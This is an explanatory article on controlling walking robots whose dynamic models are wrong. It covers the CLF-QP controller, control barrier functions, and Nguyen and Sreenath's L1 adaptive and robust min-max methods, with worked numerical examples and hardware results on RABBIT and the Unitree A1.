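# Quan Nguyen and Koushil Sreenath on Controlling Walking Robots with an Inaccurate Model

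## How a Walking Robot Is Controlled, and What a Wrong Model Does

Model-based control computes a machine's motor commands from its equations of motion. For a two-legged robot, these equations use the mass and inertia of each limb to relate the torques at the joints to the accelerations of the limbs, and a computer works through them about every millisecond. When the robot picks up a heavy load, the controller's equations no longer match the robot's motion, and it may stumble or fall.

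Quan Nguyen and Koushil Sreenath have designed controllers for walking robots whose models are inaccurate. They began publishing on this in 2015 at Carnegie Mellon University; Nguyen later moved to the University of Southern California and Sreenath to the University of California, Berkeley. Their first two papers appeared in July 2015. *L1 adaptive control for bipedal robots* combined an existing walking controller with L1 adaptive control, which estimates the model error and cancels it. *Optimal Robust Control for Bipedal Robots* presented a controller whose torques work for every model error up to an assumed size. *Optimal robust control for constrained nonlinear hybrid systems* followed in 2016, and Nguyen's Carnegie Mellon thesis, *Robust and Adaptive Dynamic Walking of Bipedal Robots*, in 2017. The fullest account of the robust method is *Robust Safety-Critical Control for Dynamic Robotics*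 (2020), which *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* published in March 2022.

All this work starts from a controller that Sreenath developed earlier with Aaron Ames, Kevin Galloway and Jessy Grizzle. Understanding how the controller works with a correct model makes it easier to see how a wrong model affects it.

### Walking as a hybrid system

The test case is RABBIT, a robot that several French laboratories began to develop in 1997. It has five rigid links. Chevallereau, Abba and colleagues (2003) give their masses as 12 kg for the torso, 6.8 kg for each thigh and 3.2 kg for each shin, a total of 32 kg. Motors drive the two hips and the two knees. RABBIT has no feet, so it has no ankles to push with. It walks in a circle around a central column, and a bar from the column to its hip stops it from toppling sideways, so it only has to balance forwards and backwards. Nguyen and Sreenath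 used a computer model of RABBIT rather than the physical robot.

While RABBIT stands on one leg, five angles describe its posture but only four motors act on them, so engineers call it underactuated. No motor can directly turn the robot about the point where it touches the ground. Gravity changes the robot's angular momentum σ about that point at the rate σ̇ = M g₀ x_c, where M is the total mass, g₀ is 9.81 m/s² and x_c is the horizontal distance from the supporting leg's end to the centre of mass. The motors influence σ only by changing the posture, and with it x_c.

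Walking is also a hybrid process, smooth for most of a step and abrupt at its end. Let x stand for the five angles and their five velocities, and u for the four torques. Then

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, while the swinging leg is in the air,

x⁺ = R(x⁻), at the instant when it lands.

Here f describes how the robot would move with its motors off, and g describes what the torques add. The reset map R turns the state just before landing into the state just after. Chevallereau and colleagues treat the landing as rigid and instantaneous, without slip or rebound, so the angles stay the same and the velocities change instantly. R also swaps the roles of the two legs.

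### Outputs and zero dynamics

A gait is a rule for how the limbs should move together. In this line of work the rule takes the form of four outputs,

y = H₀q − y_d(θ(q)),

where q holds the five angles, H₀q picks out four quantities to control (the hip and knee angles, for instance), and y_d gives their desired values. The desired values depend on θ, an angle that grows steadily as the robot moves forward over its supporting leg, and not on the time. If a push slows the robot down, the controller has no timetable to catch up with. It only has to restore the posture that belongs to the present value of θ. When all four outputs are zero, the limbs move as if gears coupled them, and engineers speak of virtual constraints.

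Four constraints on five degrees of freedom leave one, and the remaining motion is called the zero dynamics. For RABBIT, it reduces to two equations, θ̇ = σ/I(θ) and σ̇ = M g₀ x_c(θ), where I(θ) acts as an inertia. The robot behaves much like an inverted pendulum. It needs enough angular momentum at the start of a step to carry its centre of mass past the supporting leg, or it falls backwards. Before the robot walks, designers use optimization to choose y_d so that if the outputs are zero at landing, they stay zero in the next step. If each landing also multiplies σ by a factor smaller than one, the steps settle into a stable repeating gait.

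So the controller must keep the outputs near zero, and it must correct errors quickly, because the jump in velocities at landing often enlarges any error left at the end of a step.

### From the model to the torques

Differentiating y once brings in no torque, since a torque acts on accelerations. Differentiating a second time gives

ÿ = L_f²y(x) + L_gL_f y(x) u.

This is the meaning of "relative degree two": the input first shows up in the second derivative. The letter L denotes a Lie derivative, the rate at which a quantity changes along f or along g. In plain terms, L_f²y is the acceleration that the outputs would have with the motors off, and L_gL_f y, the decoupling matrix, is the acceleration that each unit of torque adds. Provided that the matrix has an inverse, the controller can apply

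u = (L_gL_f y)⁻¹(−L_f²y + μ).

Substituting this into the equation for ÿ removes the robot's own dynamics and leaves ÿ = μ. This step is called input-output linearization. Although the robot's limbs are coupled, the controller can now set the accelerations of four quantities independently and directly through the new input μ.

The older way to choose μ is a spring-and-damper law, μ = −(1/ε²)K_P y − (1/ε)K_D ẏ, with fixed matrices K_P and K_D and a number ε between 0 and 1. Ames, Galloway and colleagues (2014), in *Rapidly Exponentially Stabilizing Control Lyapunov Functions and Hybrid Zero Dynamics*, replaced the fixed law with a condition that many choices of μ can meet. They collect the outputs and their rates of change in η = (y, ẏ) and measure the total error by

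V = ηᵀPη,

where P is a positive definite matrix, so that V is zero only when η is zero. In the version for walking, the entries of y are first divided by ε. The condition on μ is

V̇ + (c₃/ε)V ≤ 0,

with c₃ a positive constant. Any μ that satisfies it at every instant (and varies smoothly enough with the state) forces V to shrink at least as fast as e^(−c₃t/ε).

The number ε thus sets the speed of convergence, and for walking it must be small enough that the error shrinks within one step by more than the next landing can enlarge it. Reducing ε also loosens the proof's bounds on V in proportion to 1/ε², but the exponential decay outweighs this once ε is small enough. Ames and colleagues concluded that if a gait is exponentially stable in the zero dynamics, it is also exponentially stable for the whole robot whenever ε is below some threshold. In their simulations of RABBIT with the controller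 that always uses the smallest sufficient μ, the error died away for ε = 0.044 and 0.047, but the gait became unstable for ε = 0.07.

That smallest μ is the solution of an optimization problem:

minimize μᵀμ, subject to V̇(η, μ) + (c₃/ε)V(η) ≤ 0.

Because ÿ = μ, the derivative V̇ depends linearly on μ. Choosing μ is therefore a quadratic program, with a quadratic objective and a linear constraint. The resulting controller is called the CLF-QP, after the control Lyapunov function (CLF) V. If the error is already falling fast enough without μ, the controller sets μ = 0. Otherwise it applies the smallest μ that achieves the required rate.

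### Torque limits and safety constraints

Ames and colleagues also ran the minimum-effort controller on MABEL, a five-link robot similar to RABBIT but with large springs in series with two of its actuators. MABEL took 77 steps. The motor torques oscillated less than under the spring-and-damper law, and the joints followed the planned gait more loosely, as expected when the controller applies only as much effort as it needs to.

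The experiment also exposed a weakness. The engineers had capped MABEL's torques for safety, and the torques reached those caps during much of the walk. Galloway, Sreenath and colleagues (2013), in *Torque Saturation in Bipedal Robotic Walking*, report that the computed torque was at times more than four times the motor's allowed limit. While a torque is at its cap, the motor cannot respond to a growing error, and V is no longer guaranteed to decay as promised.

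Their remedy was to write the caps into the quadratic program as further constraints, u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max. This creates a difficulty of its own. The decrease condition confines μ to one side of a plane, the caps confine it to a bounded region, and for a large error the two may have no point in common. The program would then have no solution, and the robot no torque command, at the moment when it most needs one. So Galloway and colleagues relaxed the decrease condition:

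minimize μᵀμ + pδ², subject to V̇ + (c₃/ε)V ≤ δ and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max.

The large number p heavily penalizes any use of δ, so the controller slows convergence only where the caps require it. A solver took a few hundred microseconds for each program, fast enough for MABEL's control rate of 1,000 updates a second. In simulation, tracking gradually worsened as the caps tightened, though one set, which allowed each motor only 1 newton metre in one direction, led to an unstable gait. Galloway and colleagues state in the later version of their paper that the earlier stability theorem no longer applies with δ in the program. Nguyen and Sreenath afterwards looked for conditions under which stability still holds.

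Some requirements cannot be relaxed in this way. A robot crossing stepping stones, for example, must put its foot on the stone. For these requirements Nguyen and Sreenath use a control barrier function, following earlier work by others. The safe states are those where a function h satisfies h(x) ≥ 0, and the barrier function is B = 1/h, which grows without limit as the state nears the edge of the safe set. The controller must choose u so that Ḃ ≤ γ/B, for some positive γ. In terms of h, this condition is ḣ ≥ −γh³. The state may approach the edge quickly from far away, but the permitted speed falls to zero as h does, and a state that starts inside the safe set stays inside. The condition is linear in u, so it fits into the same quadratic program as the relaxed condition on V, but it has no δ to relax it.

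### What a wrong model does

Every formula so far assumes that f and g are known exactly. Chevallereau and colleagues list reasons why they are not, including gear friction, bending of the bar, poor estimates of the links' inertia and landings that are not fully rigid. When they changed all of RABBIT's masses and inertias by ±20% in simulation, the gait stayed stable, though the walking speed and peak torques generally changed. Nguyen and Sreenath tested much larger errors. The journal paper adds up to 15 kg to the torso of the 32 kg robot, and the 2015 robust-control paper increases mass and inertia by up to 200%.

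Suppose, then, that the controller has only a nominal model, f̃ and g̃. It computes

u = (L_g̃L_f̃ y)⁻¹(−L_f̃²y + μ),

but the robot responds according to the true f and g. Putting this torque into the true equation for ÿ gives, in place of ÿ = μ,

ÿ = μ + Δ₁ + Δ₂μ,

with

Δ₂ = L_gL_f y (L_g̃L_f̃ y)⁻¹ − I,

Δ₁ = L_f²y − L_gL_f y (L_g̃L_f̃ y)⁻¹ L_f̃²y.

The matrix Δ₂ measures the difference between a torque's actual effect and the effect the nominal model predicts. The vector Δ₁ is the acceleration left over because the controller has cancelled the wrong dynamics, and it remains even when μ is zero. Both are zero if the nominal model matches the true one. An extra load generally makes both nonzero, since the robot's inertia affects both f and g.

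A much simpler machine makes the difference concrete. The following is an illustration, not one of Nguyen and Sreenath's tests. A motor lifts a mass straight up with force u, and y is the height above the target. The nominal mass is m, but the true mass is k times m. The controller applies u = m(g₀ + μ), which would hold the nominal mass against gravity and accelerate it by μ. The true acceleration is

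ÿ = m(g₀ + μ)/(km) − g₀ = μ + g₀(1/k − 1) + (1/k − 1)μ,

so that Δ₁ = g₀(1/k − 1) and Δ₂ = 1/k − 1. The two values of k below correspond to a 15 kg load on a 32 kg robot and to a tripled mass.

| True mass ÷ nominal mass (k) | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.47 | −0.32 | −3.14 m/s² |
| 3 | −0.67 | −6.54 m/s² |

Because of Δ₁, the mass cannot stay at rest at the target. When it is at rest there, the error is zero, so the controller sets μ = 0, and the mass accelerates downwards at 3.14 m/s² for k = 1.47. Under a spring-and-damper law with a stiffness of 100 per second squared, the mass settles where the spring term makes up for the missing force, about 4.6 cm below the target for k = 1.47 and 19.6 cm below it for k = 3. On a walking robot, Δ₁ varies with posture and speed, so the outputs do not settle at a fixed offset.

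Δ₂ acts on the correction itself. With k = 3, the mass gets only a third of each commanded acceleration, as if the stiffness and damping had both been cut to a third. If the law was tuned to bring the nominal mass back without overshoot, the heavier mass overshoots, and its oscillations die away a third as fast as the nominal mass's error would. Slower convergence is a nuisance for the lifted mass, but it can make a walking robot's gait fail, because the robot has to remove its error before the next landing. With several outputs Δ₂ is a matrix, so a torque meant to correct one joint can also disturb another, and Nguyen and Sreenath warn that it could destabilize the robot.

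The quadratic program alone does not protect against this, because it computes V̇ from the nominal model. On MABEL, the calculated decrease in V always met the required rate, but the actual V rose early in the step. Ames and colleagues attribute the rise to the torque caps and model error together, and their data do not separate the two. Similarly, if the barrier condition uses Ḃ from the wrong model, the state can leave the safe set by an amount that depends on the size of the model error.

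## Adaptive Control: Estimating the Model Error and Cancelling It

An adaptive controller compares the robot's motion with the nominal model's prediction while the robot moves, infers the model error from the difference, and adds an input that cancels the error. Nguyen and Sreenath brought one such method, L1 adaptive control, to two-legged walking in their first 2015 paper.

This kind of adaptive controller needs a reference model, which describes how the machine would behave if the nominal model were correct. The reference model is usually a linear system with fixed gains, but in the 2015 design it is a system under the CLF-QP controller. That controller switches μ between zero and the smallest sufficient value, which no fixed gain matrix can reproduce, so the reference model is nonlinear. The advantage is that the adaptive part targets the walking controller's own rate of convergence.

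Sombolestan, Chen and Nguyen (2020) later applied the scheme to a four-legged robot in *Adaptive Force-based Control for Legged Robots*. The equations below follow their version, with the inputs renamed to match the CLF-QP. The results from the 2015 paper are taken from its abstract.

### The estimation loop

A single vector can stand for both of the error terms that a wrong model adds to ÿ = μ:

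ÿ = μ + θ, with θ = Δ₁ + Δ₂μ.

From here on θ means this acceleration error, and no longer the angle that sets the pace of the gait. Sombolestan and colleagues write it as

θ = α(t)‖η‖ + β(t),

where ‖η‖ is the size of the tracking error. The vector β is what remains when tracking is perfect, such as the pull of an unmodelled weight, and α‖η‖ is a part that scales with the tracking error. Some α and β fit any θ at any instant, so this form requires no knowledge of what causes the error. But α and β are generally not constants, even if the load is. For the lifted mass of the previous section, the correction μ points up when the mass is too low and down when it is too high, while ‖η‖ is never negative. If β stands for the constant pull of the load, α has to change sign as the correction does.

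The controller next splits its input into μ = μ₁ + μ₂ (u₁ and u₂ in the original notation). The first part does the tracking and comes from the CLF-QP in the 2015 design. The second part is there to cancel θ. Beside the robot, the computer runs a state predictor, a simulation of the outputs that uses the current estimate of the error. Hats mark the predictor's quantities:

robot: ÿ = μ₁ + μ₂ + θ,

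predictor: d²ŷ/dt² = μ̂₁ + μ₂ + θ̂, with θ̂ = α̂‖η‖ + β̂.

Here μ̂₁ is the tracking law applied to the predictor's state η̂. If the estimate is right and both start from the same state, they move together. A gap η̃ = η̂ − η therefore reveals a wrong estimate, and the controller corrects the estimate in proportion to the gap:

dα̂/dt = Γ Proj(α̂, −HᵀPη̃‖η‖),

dβ̂/dt = Γ Proj(β̂, −HᵀPη̃).

P is a positive definite matrix like the one in V, H is the matrix through which accelerations enter the rate of change of η, and Γ is the adaptation gain. Suppose the lifted mass is at rest at its target when an added load increases it to 1.47 times its nominal value. The mass begins to fall with an acceleration of 3.14 m/s², while the predictor, with θ̂ = 0, stays where it is. After 10 milliseconds the mass is moving down at about 3 cm/s. The gap in velocity is positive, so the update pushes β̂ below zero,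 and the predictor begins to fall as well.

Sensor noise, or an error that changes too fast to follow, could drive the estimates further and further from the true values. The projection operator Proj prevents this by keeping the estimates inside a chosen region. It does not change the update when the estimate is well inside the region, but at the edge it removes any part of the update that would move the estimate outside. The designer has to make the region large enough to contain the true α and β, so the adaptive method also assumes a limit on the model error.

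If the controller then sets μ₂ = −θ̂ and the estimate is correct, ÿ = μ₁ and the outputs behave as they would with a correct model. For the lifted mass at rest, the estimate has to reach −4.6 m/s², not the −3.14 m/s² at which the mass initially falls, because the heavier mass also accelerates less under the cancelling force. That force is the nominal mass times 4.6 m/s², which equals the weight of the load.

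### Why the controller filters the estimate

A large Γ makes the estimate fast, but it also makes it jittery. If the motors followed every fluctuation, the torques would shake the robot. With a smaller Γ the torques would be smoother, but the estimate would take longer to catch up with a new load. L1 adaptive control keeps Γ large and smooths only what reaches the motors:

μ₂ = −C(s)θ̂, with C(s) = ω_n²/(s² + 2ζω_n s + ω_n²).

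C(s) is a low-pass filter, which passes slow changes and weakens fast ones. Substituting s = iω gives its effect on an oscillation at ω radians per second. At zero frequency C equals 1, so the filter eventually passes a constant estimate in full. The designer can now choose Γ for fast estimation and ω_n for smooth torque. The predictor receives the same filtered μ₂ as the robot, so the filter does not itself cause a difference between the two.

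Sombolestan and colleagues use ω_n = 400 rad/s and ζ = 0.7. If the estimate is perfect and θ oscillates at 10 rad/s (about 1.6 cycles per second), the filter leaves a fraction |1 − C(10i)|, or about 3.5%, of θ uncancelled. With ω_n = 40 rad/s, it leaves about 36%. Nearly all of this remainder comes from delay. The cancelling input is almost exactly the right size, but it arrives 3.5 milliseconds late with the faster filter and 36 milliseconds late with the slower one. The table shows the other side of the trade-off, calculated from the same formula.

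| | ω_n = 400 rad/s | ω_n = 40 rad/s |
|---|---|---|
| Uncancelled part of an error at 10 rad/s | 3.5% | 36% |
| Part of a 400 rad/s ripple in the estimate that reaches μ₂ | 71% | 1% |
| Time to settle within 2% after a sudden change | 15 ms | 150 ms |

Wang and Hovakimyan had already studied how to combine such a filter with a nonlinear reference model in their 2011 paper *L1 Adaptive Controller for Nonlinear Reference Systems*, with power grids in mind. They compared the real system with an intermediate one that cancels only the part of the error that passes through the filter, and compared the intermediate system with an ideal one whose controller is given the error and cancels it exactly. A larger Γ brings the real system closer to the intermediate one, and a larger filter bandwidth brings the intermediate one closer to the ideal. However, raising the bandwidth reduces robustness, and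 without a filter their proof no longer bounds the control signal.

Their theorem does not extend directly to a walking robot under a CLF-QP. It covers systems with one input and no jumps, and it requires the ideal system's derivatives with respect to the state to be continuous. A CLF-QP has a kink where μ leaves zero, which violates that condition.

### The 2015 claim and the later proof

In simulation, Nguyen and Sreenath report exponential stability of the RABBIT model "with an unchanged rate of convergence" under different levels of model uncertainty, meaning that the tracking error decays to zero as quickly as it would with a correct model.

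What Sombolestan and colleagues prove for their four-legged version is weaker. They assume that α, β and their time derivatives are bounded, and they combine the prediction gap and the estimation errors α̃ = α̂ − α and β̃ = β̂ − β in one function:

Ṽ = η̃ᵀPη̃ + α̃ᵀΓ⁻¹α̃ + β̃ᵀΓ⁻¹β̃.

They then show that Ṽ decreases whenever it exceeds a certain level. One part of that level grows with the allowed size and speed of change of α and β, and shrinks as Γ increases. The other part comes from friction and force limits at the feet, which can keep the controller from producing the desired acceleration. Increasing Γ does not reduce this part. The robot therefore stays close to its predictor, but the proof does not show that the estimates become correct, since its bounds on α̃ and β̃ are looser than those the projection already provides.

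The two results can both hold. In a repeating gait θ keeps changing, and a filter that lags always leaves a remainder, so the tracking error should decay to a small value and stay near it. If the filter is fast, that value may be too small to notice in a simulation. However, the later work derives only the bound as a general guarantee, and the bound depends on the assumption about the derivatives of α and β.

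### Foot landings

Walking generally violates that assumption at landings. Δ₁ and Δ₂ depend on the robot's state, so when the state jumps at a landing, θ generally jumps too. At least one of α and β must then jump with it, so its derivative is not bounded. Just after the landing, θ̂ still has its earlier value. Even if the estimator corrected itself immediately, the faster filter would take about 15 milliseconds to pass the correction on.

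The robot's velocities after a landing depend on its true masses, so a predictor that uses the nominal masses would predict the wrong velocities, and the estimator would treat the difference from the measured velocities as an acceleration error. Restarting the predictor from the measured state after each landing would remove that difference, but θ would still jump.

The derivatives may well be bounded between landings, and the proof could then apply to each step separately. A guarantee for the whole walk would also need a condition on how fast the error shrinks within a step, like the one Ames and colleagues placed on ε. Nguyen and Sreenath say their design is for "underactuated hybrid systems", but their abstract includes no such condition for the adaptive part and no rule for handling the estimates at a landing. Sombolestan and colleagues treat the motion as continuous throughout their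 proof.

In *Adaptive Robust Tracking Control for Hybrid Models of 3-D Bipedal Robotic Walking*, Gu and Yuan argue that it may not be appropriate to model a walking robot as a continuous system, as earlier adaptive and robust controllers often did. The jumps at landing are nonlinear, the robot's state determines when they happen, and they are over too quickly for any motor to influence them. A controller that stabilizes the motion between landings may therefore fail to stabilize the walk.

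Their own controller acts only between landings, but they choose its gains with the landings in mind. They follow a Lyapunov function (a measure of error like V) through each landing and derive conditions on the gains under which the whole walk is stable. They also restart part of the controller at every step so that the combined error signal used for feedback and estimation begins at zero. Instead of an acceleration error, they estimate physical parameters such as the masses of the links, which stay the same when a landing abruptly changes the robot's velocities.

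Gu and Yuan answer the objection only for robots with as many motors as degrees of freedom, and they test their controller in simulation on such robots. Their result does not cover RABBIT, which is underactuated. In *Data-driven Adaptation for Robust Bipedal Locomotion with Step-to-Step Dynamics*, Dai, Xiong and colleagues use a method that does suit underactuated robots. They adapt a model that relates the robot's state at one step to its state at the next. The model therefore covers the landing, and the controller uses the model to decide where to place the foot.

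### Tests on a four-legged robot

Quan Nguyen's later group got its hardware evidence for L1 adaptation from the Unitree A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot. Sombolestan and colleagues loaded the robot's back with weights that the controller's model did not include, and compared the same controller with and without adaptation.

| Test | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Standing, 6 kg | Barely stood up; height about 20 cm off | Height about 2 cm off |
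| Standing, 11 kg | Not reported | Height less than 5 cm off |
| Walking, 3 kg | Fell within 2 seconds | Not reported |
| Walking, 6 kg | Not reported | Walked in all directions |

A load of 6 kg is half the A1's weight, about the same proportion as the 15 kg that Nguyen and Sreenath add to RABBIT in their journal paper. The control problems differ in other ways, since on the A1 η describes the position and orientation of the body instead of the joints, and μ₁ comes from a spring-and-damper law. A quadratic program then divides the required force among the feet, within friction limits. The A1 also always kept three feet on the ground, so these experiments barely tested the assumption about landings.

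In *Adaptive Force-Based Control of Dynamic Legged Locomotion over Uneven Terrain*, Sombolestan and Nguyen (2023) tried faster gaits and replaced the spring-and-damper law with model predictive control (MPC), which plans the foot forces over a short time ahead. Running at 1 m/s, the A1 carried 5 kg in a trot and 3 kg in a bound, a gait in which the front and rear pairs of feet land alternately. Without adaptation, it collapsed under 3 kg while walking. The predictor needed its own MPC, so Sombolestan and Nguyen gave both MPCs the same gait schedule and fed the real foot positions to the predictor. This keeps the two synchronized as feet land and lift off, but their theorem again only bounds the errors and does not include velocity jumps.

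These experiments are strong evidence for compensating for the load, but weaker evidence for L1 adaptation in particular. A load on the back of a standing robot produces a nearly constant error, which a conventional integral term (one that adds up past errors) might also remove. Neither paper compares L1 adaptation with such a term. *Predictive Control with Indirect Adaptive Laws for Payload Transportation by Quadrupedal Robots* (2026) also criticizes the significant computation needed to run two MPCs, and compares a different adaptive MPC with a simplified L1 version over random terrain.

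### Recent work on two-legged robots

In *L1 Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Underactuated Systems* (2022), Nguyen and Sreenath returned to the method and combined it with the safety constraints of the previous section. The closest recent hardware tests on two-legged robots use other methods. *Gait-Net-augmented Implicit Kino-dynamic MPC for Dynamic Variable-frequency Humanoid Locomotion over Discrete Terrains* (2025) reports that a small humanoid kept its balance under an unknown payload by changing the duration of each step. The robot also pushed a cart with an unknown load of 35 kg, more than twice the robot's mass.

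*Adaptive Whole-Body MPC with Optimal Posture Planning for Humanoid Robots* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a full-scale humanoid that lifts and carries unknown objects. The first author is Manh Cuong Nguyen of VinRobotics, not Quan Nguyen. The controller measures how far the robot is from balance rather than estimating model error, then looks up a corrective moment in a table of 125 hand-written rules for each axis, blending neighbouring rules.

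Manh Cuong Nguyen and colleagues chose this deliberately. They argue that model-based adaptive and robust controllers need a model of the disturbance, a reliable bound on it, or an estimate of the payload, which are noisy and slow to converge on a full-scale humanoid, and that unbounded adaptive gains can drift. L1 adaptation avoids part of this criticism because it never identifies the payload and the projection keeps its estimates bounded. It still has to infer an acceleration error from noisy measurements, and it needs a region known to contain that error. Manh Cuong Nguyen and colleagues did not test L1 adaptation on their robot, and they left a numerical comparison with an ordinary controller that includes an integral term to future work.

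## Robust Control: Allowing for the Worst Error Within a Bound

Like L1 adaptation, robust control needs a region known to contain the model error, but it does not estimate the error. At every instant, the controller chooses an input that would reduce the tracking error fast enough for any model error within a fixed bound, including the worst. Because no estimate has to catch up after a landing, the input is adequate just before and just after it, as long as the bound covers the error at both moments.

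Nguyen and Sreenath's 2015 robust controller is a version of the CLF-QP. In simulation, it kept RABBIT on its planned gait with up to 200% added to the robot's mass and inertia. *Robustness to Inertial Parameter Errors for Legged Robots Balancing on Level Ground* (2017), by Giftsun, Del Prete and Lamiraux, describes the method as ensuring stability despite bounded errors in the linearized dynamics (the equation for ÿ). In 2016, Nguyen and Sreenath extended robust control to systems with constraints. Their journal paper covers stability, safety and contact forces in one quadratic program and presents its min-max formulation as new. The equations below come from the journal paper, with simpler symbols.

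### Reducing the model error to two numbers

A wrong model changes the outputs' acceleration from μ to μ + Δ₁ + Δ₂μ. On RABBIT, Δ₁ has four entries and Δ₂ has sixteen, and checking an input against every combination of twenty unknown numbers would take a lot of computation for a controller that has about a millisecond. But the CLF-QP constrains only the rate of change of V, so the twenty errors matter only through their combined effect on that rate.

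With a correct model the rate would be

V̇ = b + aμ,

where b is the rate at which V would change if μ were zero, and the row vector a gives the effect of each entry of μ on V̇. Both depend only on η and P, so the controller can calculate them without knowing the robot's masses. With the wrong model the true rate is

V̇ = b + a(μ + Δ₁ + Δ₂μ) = b + d₁ + (1 + d₂)v,

with v = aμ, d₁ = aΔ₁ and d₂ = aΔ₂μ/(aμ). All three are single numbers. The controller chooses v, the part of μ that acts on V. The error d₁ shifts V̇ whatever the controller does, and d₂ makes the input more or less effective than the nominal model predicts.

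Nguyen and Sreenath assume that |d₁| ≤ D₁ and |d₂| ≤ D₂ for two known bounds, and require V to fall at the usual rate for every pair of errors within them:

minimize μᵀμ, subject to max [b + d₁ + (1 + d₂)v] + (c₃/ε)V ≤ 0,

where the maximum runs over all permitted d₁ and d₂. This is a min-max problem, since a minimization has a maximization inside it. Such problems can be slow to solve, but this one is easy. The expression in brackets is linear in d₁ and, for a given v, linear in d₂, so its maximum lies at the ends of the two intervals. The worst d₁ is always D₁. The worst d₂ is D₂ if v is positive and −D₂ if v is negative. Since the sign of v is not known in advance, the controller imposes the condition for both:

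Ψ + (1 + D₂)v ≤ 0,

Ψ + (1 − D₂)v ≤ 0,

with Ψ = b + (c₃/ε)V + D₁.

These are two linear inequalities in place of the one in the original CLF-QP, so the problem is still a quadratic program. Without other constraints, its solution can be written down. If Ψ ≤ 0, then V is falling fast enough even in the worst case, and μ is zero. If Ψ is positive, v has to be negative, the second inequality is the stricter one, and the smallest sufficient input is

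μ = −aᵀΨ / ((1 − D₂)‖a‖²).

Setting D₁ = D₂ = 0 gives the solution of the nominal CLF-QP. Compared with that solution, a positive D₁ makes the controller act earlier and more strongly, and D₂ multiplies its effort by 1/(1 − D₂). For the lifted mass described earlier, tripling the true mass gave Δ₂ = −2/3. With D₂ = 2/3, the multiplier is 3, which exactly offsets the input's reduced effect. As D₂ approaches 1, the required input grows without limit, because the bound then allows for a robot on which the motors have almost no effect.

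With one output, d₂ equals Δ₂, but with four it is the ratio of aΔ₂μ to aμ, so it depends on the direction of μ as well as on the model error. In the solution above, μ points along aᵀ, and |d₂| cannot exceed the largest factor by which Δ₂ stretches any vector. Torque limits and contact constraints can turn μ away from aᵀ. Then aμ may be small while aΔ₂μ is not, in which case the same load on the same robot produces a larger d₂.

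### An example with one output

The numbers in this illustration are not Nguyen and Sreenath's. Take a single output y with

V = 1.5y² + yẏ + 0.5ẏ²,

and require V̇ ≤ −0.5V. At the moment in question y = 0.1 and ẏ = 0, and both |Δ₁| and |Δ₂| are at most 0.5.

Differentiating V gives V̇ = 3yẏ + ẏ² + (y + ẏ)ÿ. With y = 0.1 and ẏ = 0, this becomes V̇ = 0.1ÿ, so b = 0 and a = 0.1. V is 0.015, and V̇ must be −0.0075 or lower. The nominal controller treats ÿ as equal to μ and uses the input smallest in magnitude that meets the requirement, μ = −0.075.

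For the robust controller, D₁ = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and D₂ = 0.5, so Ψ = 0.0075 + 0.05 = 0.0575. The first inequality requires v ≤ −0.038 and the second requires v ≤ −0.115. The second is stricter, so v = −0.115, and dividing by a gives μ = −1.15.

| Model error | V̇ with the nominal input, μ = −0.075 | V̇ with the robust input, μ = −1.15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.0075 | −0.115 |
| Least favourable (Δ₁ = 0.5, Δ₂ = −0.5) | +0.046 | −0.0075 |
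| Most favourable (Δ₁ = −0.5, Δ₂ = 0.5) | −0.061 | −0.22 |

In the least favourable case, the nominal input lets the tracking error grow, while the robust input still achieves exactly the required rate. If the model is correct (first row), the robust controller uses about 15 times the effort it needs. Most of the excess comes from the bound on Δ₁, since allowing for Δ₂ alone would only double μ to −0.15. Nguyen and Sreenath acknowledge that control for the worst case can be aggressive, which they call a typical drawback of robust controllers.

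### Safety constraints and contact forces

The barrier condition needs the same treatment, because a wrong model also gives the wrong Ḃ. Let r be the value of Ḃ that the nominal model predicts for a given torque. Nguyen and Sreenath write the true value as r + e₁ + e₂r, assume bounds |e₁| ≤ E₁ and |e₂| ≤ E₂, and replace the condition Ḃ ≤ γ/B with

E₁ + (1 + E₂)r ≤ γ/B and E₁ + (1 − E₂)r ≤ γ/B.

Since B = 1/h, the right-hand side is γh. Far from the edge of the safe set, γh is large and the state may still approach the edge, but not as fast as the nominal condition allows. Once h falls below E₁/γ, the controller has to make r negative, which according to the nominal model means moving the state away from the edge. In effect, the robust condition adds a buffer zone inside the safe set that widens as the assumed error grows. A limit on a position, such as where a foot may land, needs a function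 h that also involves velocity, because otherwise the torque would not appear in ḣ and the controller could not use it to satisfy the condition.

The limits on contact forces are a third part of the controller that depends on the model. RABBIT's supporting leg can only push on the ground, and it slips if the horizontal force is too large compared with the vertical one. Nguyen and Sreenath require the vertical force to stay above a tenth of the robot's weight, about 31 newtons, and the ratio of horizontal to vertical force to stay below 0.8. The controller predicts these forces from the torques and the equations of motion, so an unknown load makes the prediction wrong. When the robot stands still, the vertical force is 314 newtons without a load and 461 with 15 kg on the torso. The forces depend linearly on the torques, so each limit can be written as a linear inequality, except that the friction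 limit needs two, one for each direction of slipping. Each inequality then gets its own pair of bounds and splits in two, just as the condition on V does.

Torque limits need no allowance for model error, because the controller itself computes u, and u ≤ u_max contains neither f nor g. A wrong estimate of the robot's weight doesn't change whether a command of 50 newton metres is within the limit.

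The full controller combines all the requirements in one program. As in the nominal version, only the decrease of V may fall short, by the penalized amount δ, so when the requirements conflict, the robot tracks less accurately to keep its foothold.

### Other ways to describe the error

A robot's operator may well know that its load will never exceed 15 kg, but D₁ and D₂ are not in kilograms, and converting the load limit into values for them takes further work. Giftsun and colleagues instead place the bound on the physical parameters. They assume that each link's mass and centre of mass lie within known ranges, and look for joint accelerations that keep a standing humanoid balanced for all values in those ranges.

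Their worst case is also quick to compute. The position of the robot's centre of mass is nearly linear in the parameters, so the maximum lies at a corner of the ranges, and the computer can find the worst corner for each link separately in a few microseconds. In simulations of the HRP-2 humanoid reaching for a distant target, with mass errors of up to 10 or 20% and centre-of-mass errors of up to 10 to 40 mm, the robot fell in 31 to 49% of runs with the standard controller and 1 to 14% with the robust one. The robust controller was also more conservative, stopping the robot's hand an average of 60 to 122 mm from the target, against 49 to 59 mm for the standard controller.

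However, this approach covers only the effect of the parameters on the centre of mass. The equations of motion in the same controller still use nominal values, because the mass matrix depends on the parameters in a highly nonlinear way. Nguyen and Sreenath's d₁ and d₂ include every effect, linear or nonlinear, that a wrong parameter has on V̇, which is the main advantage of bounding the error where they do.

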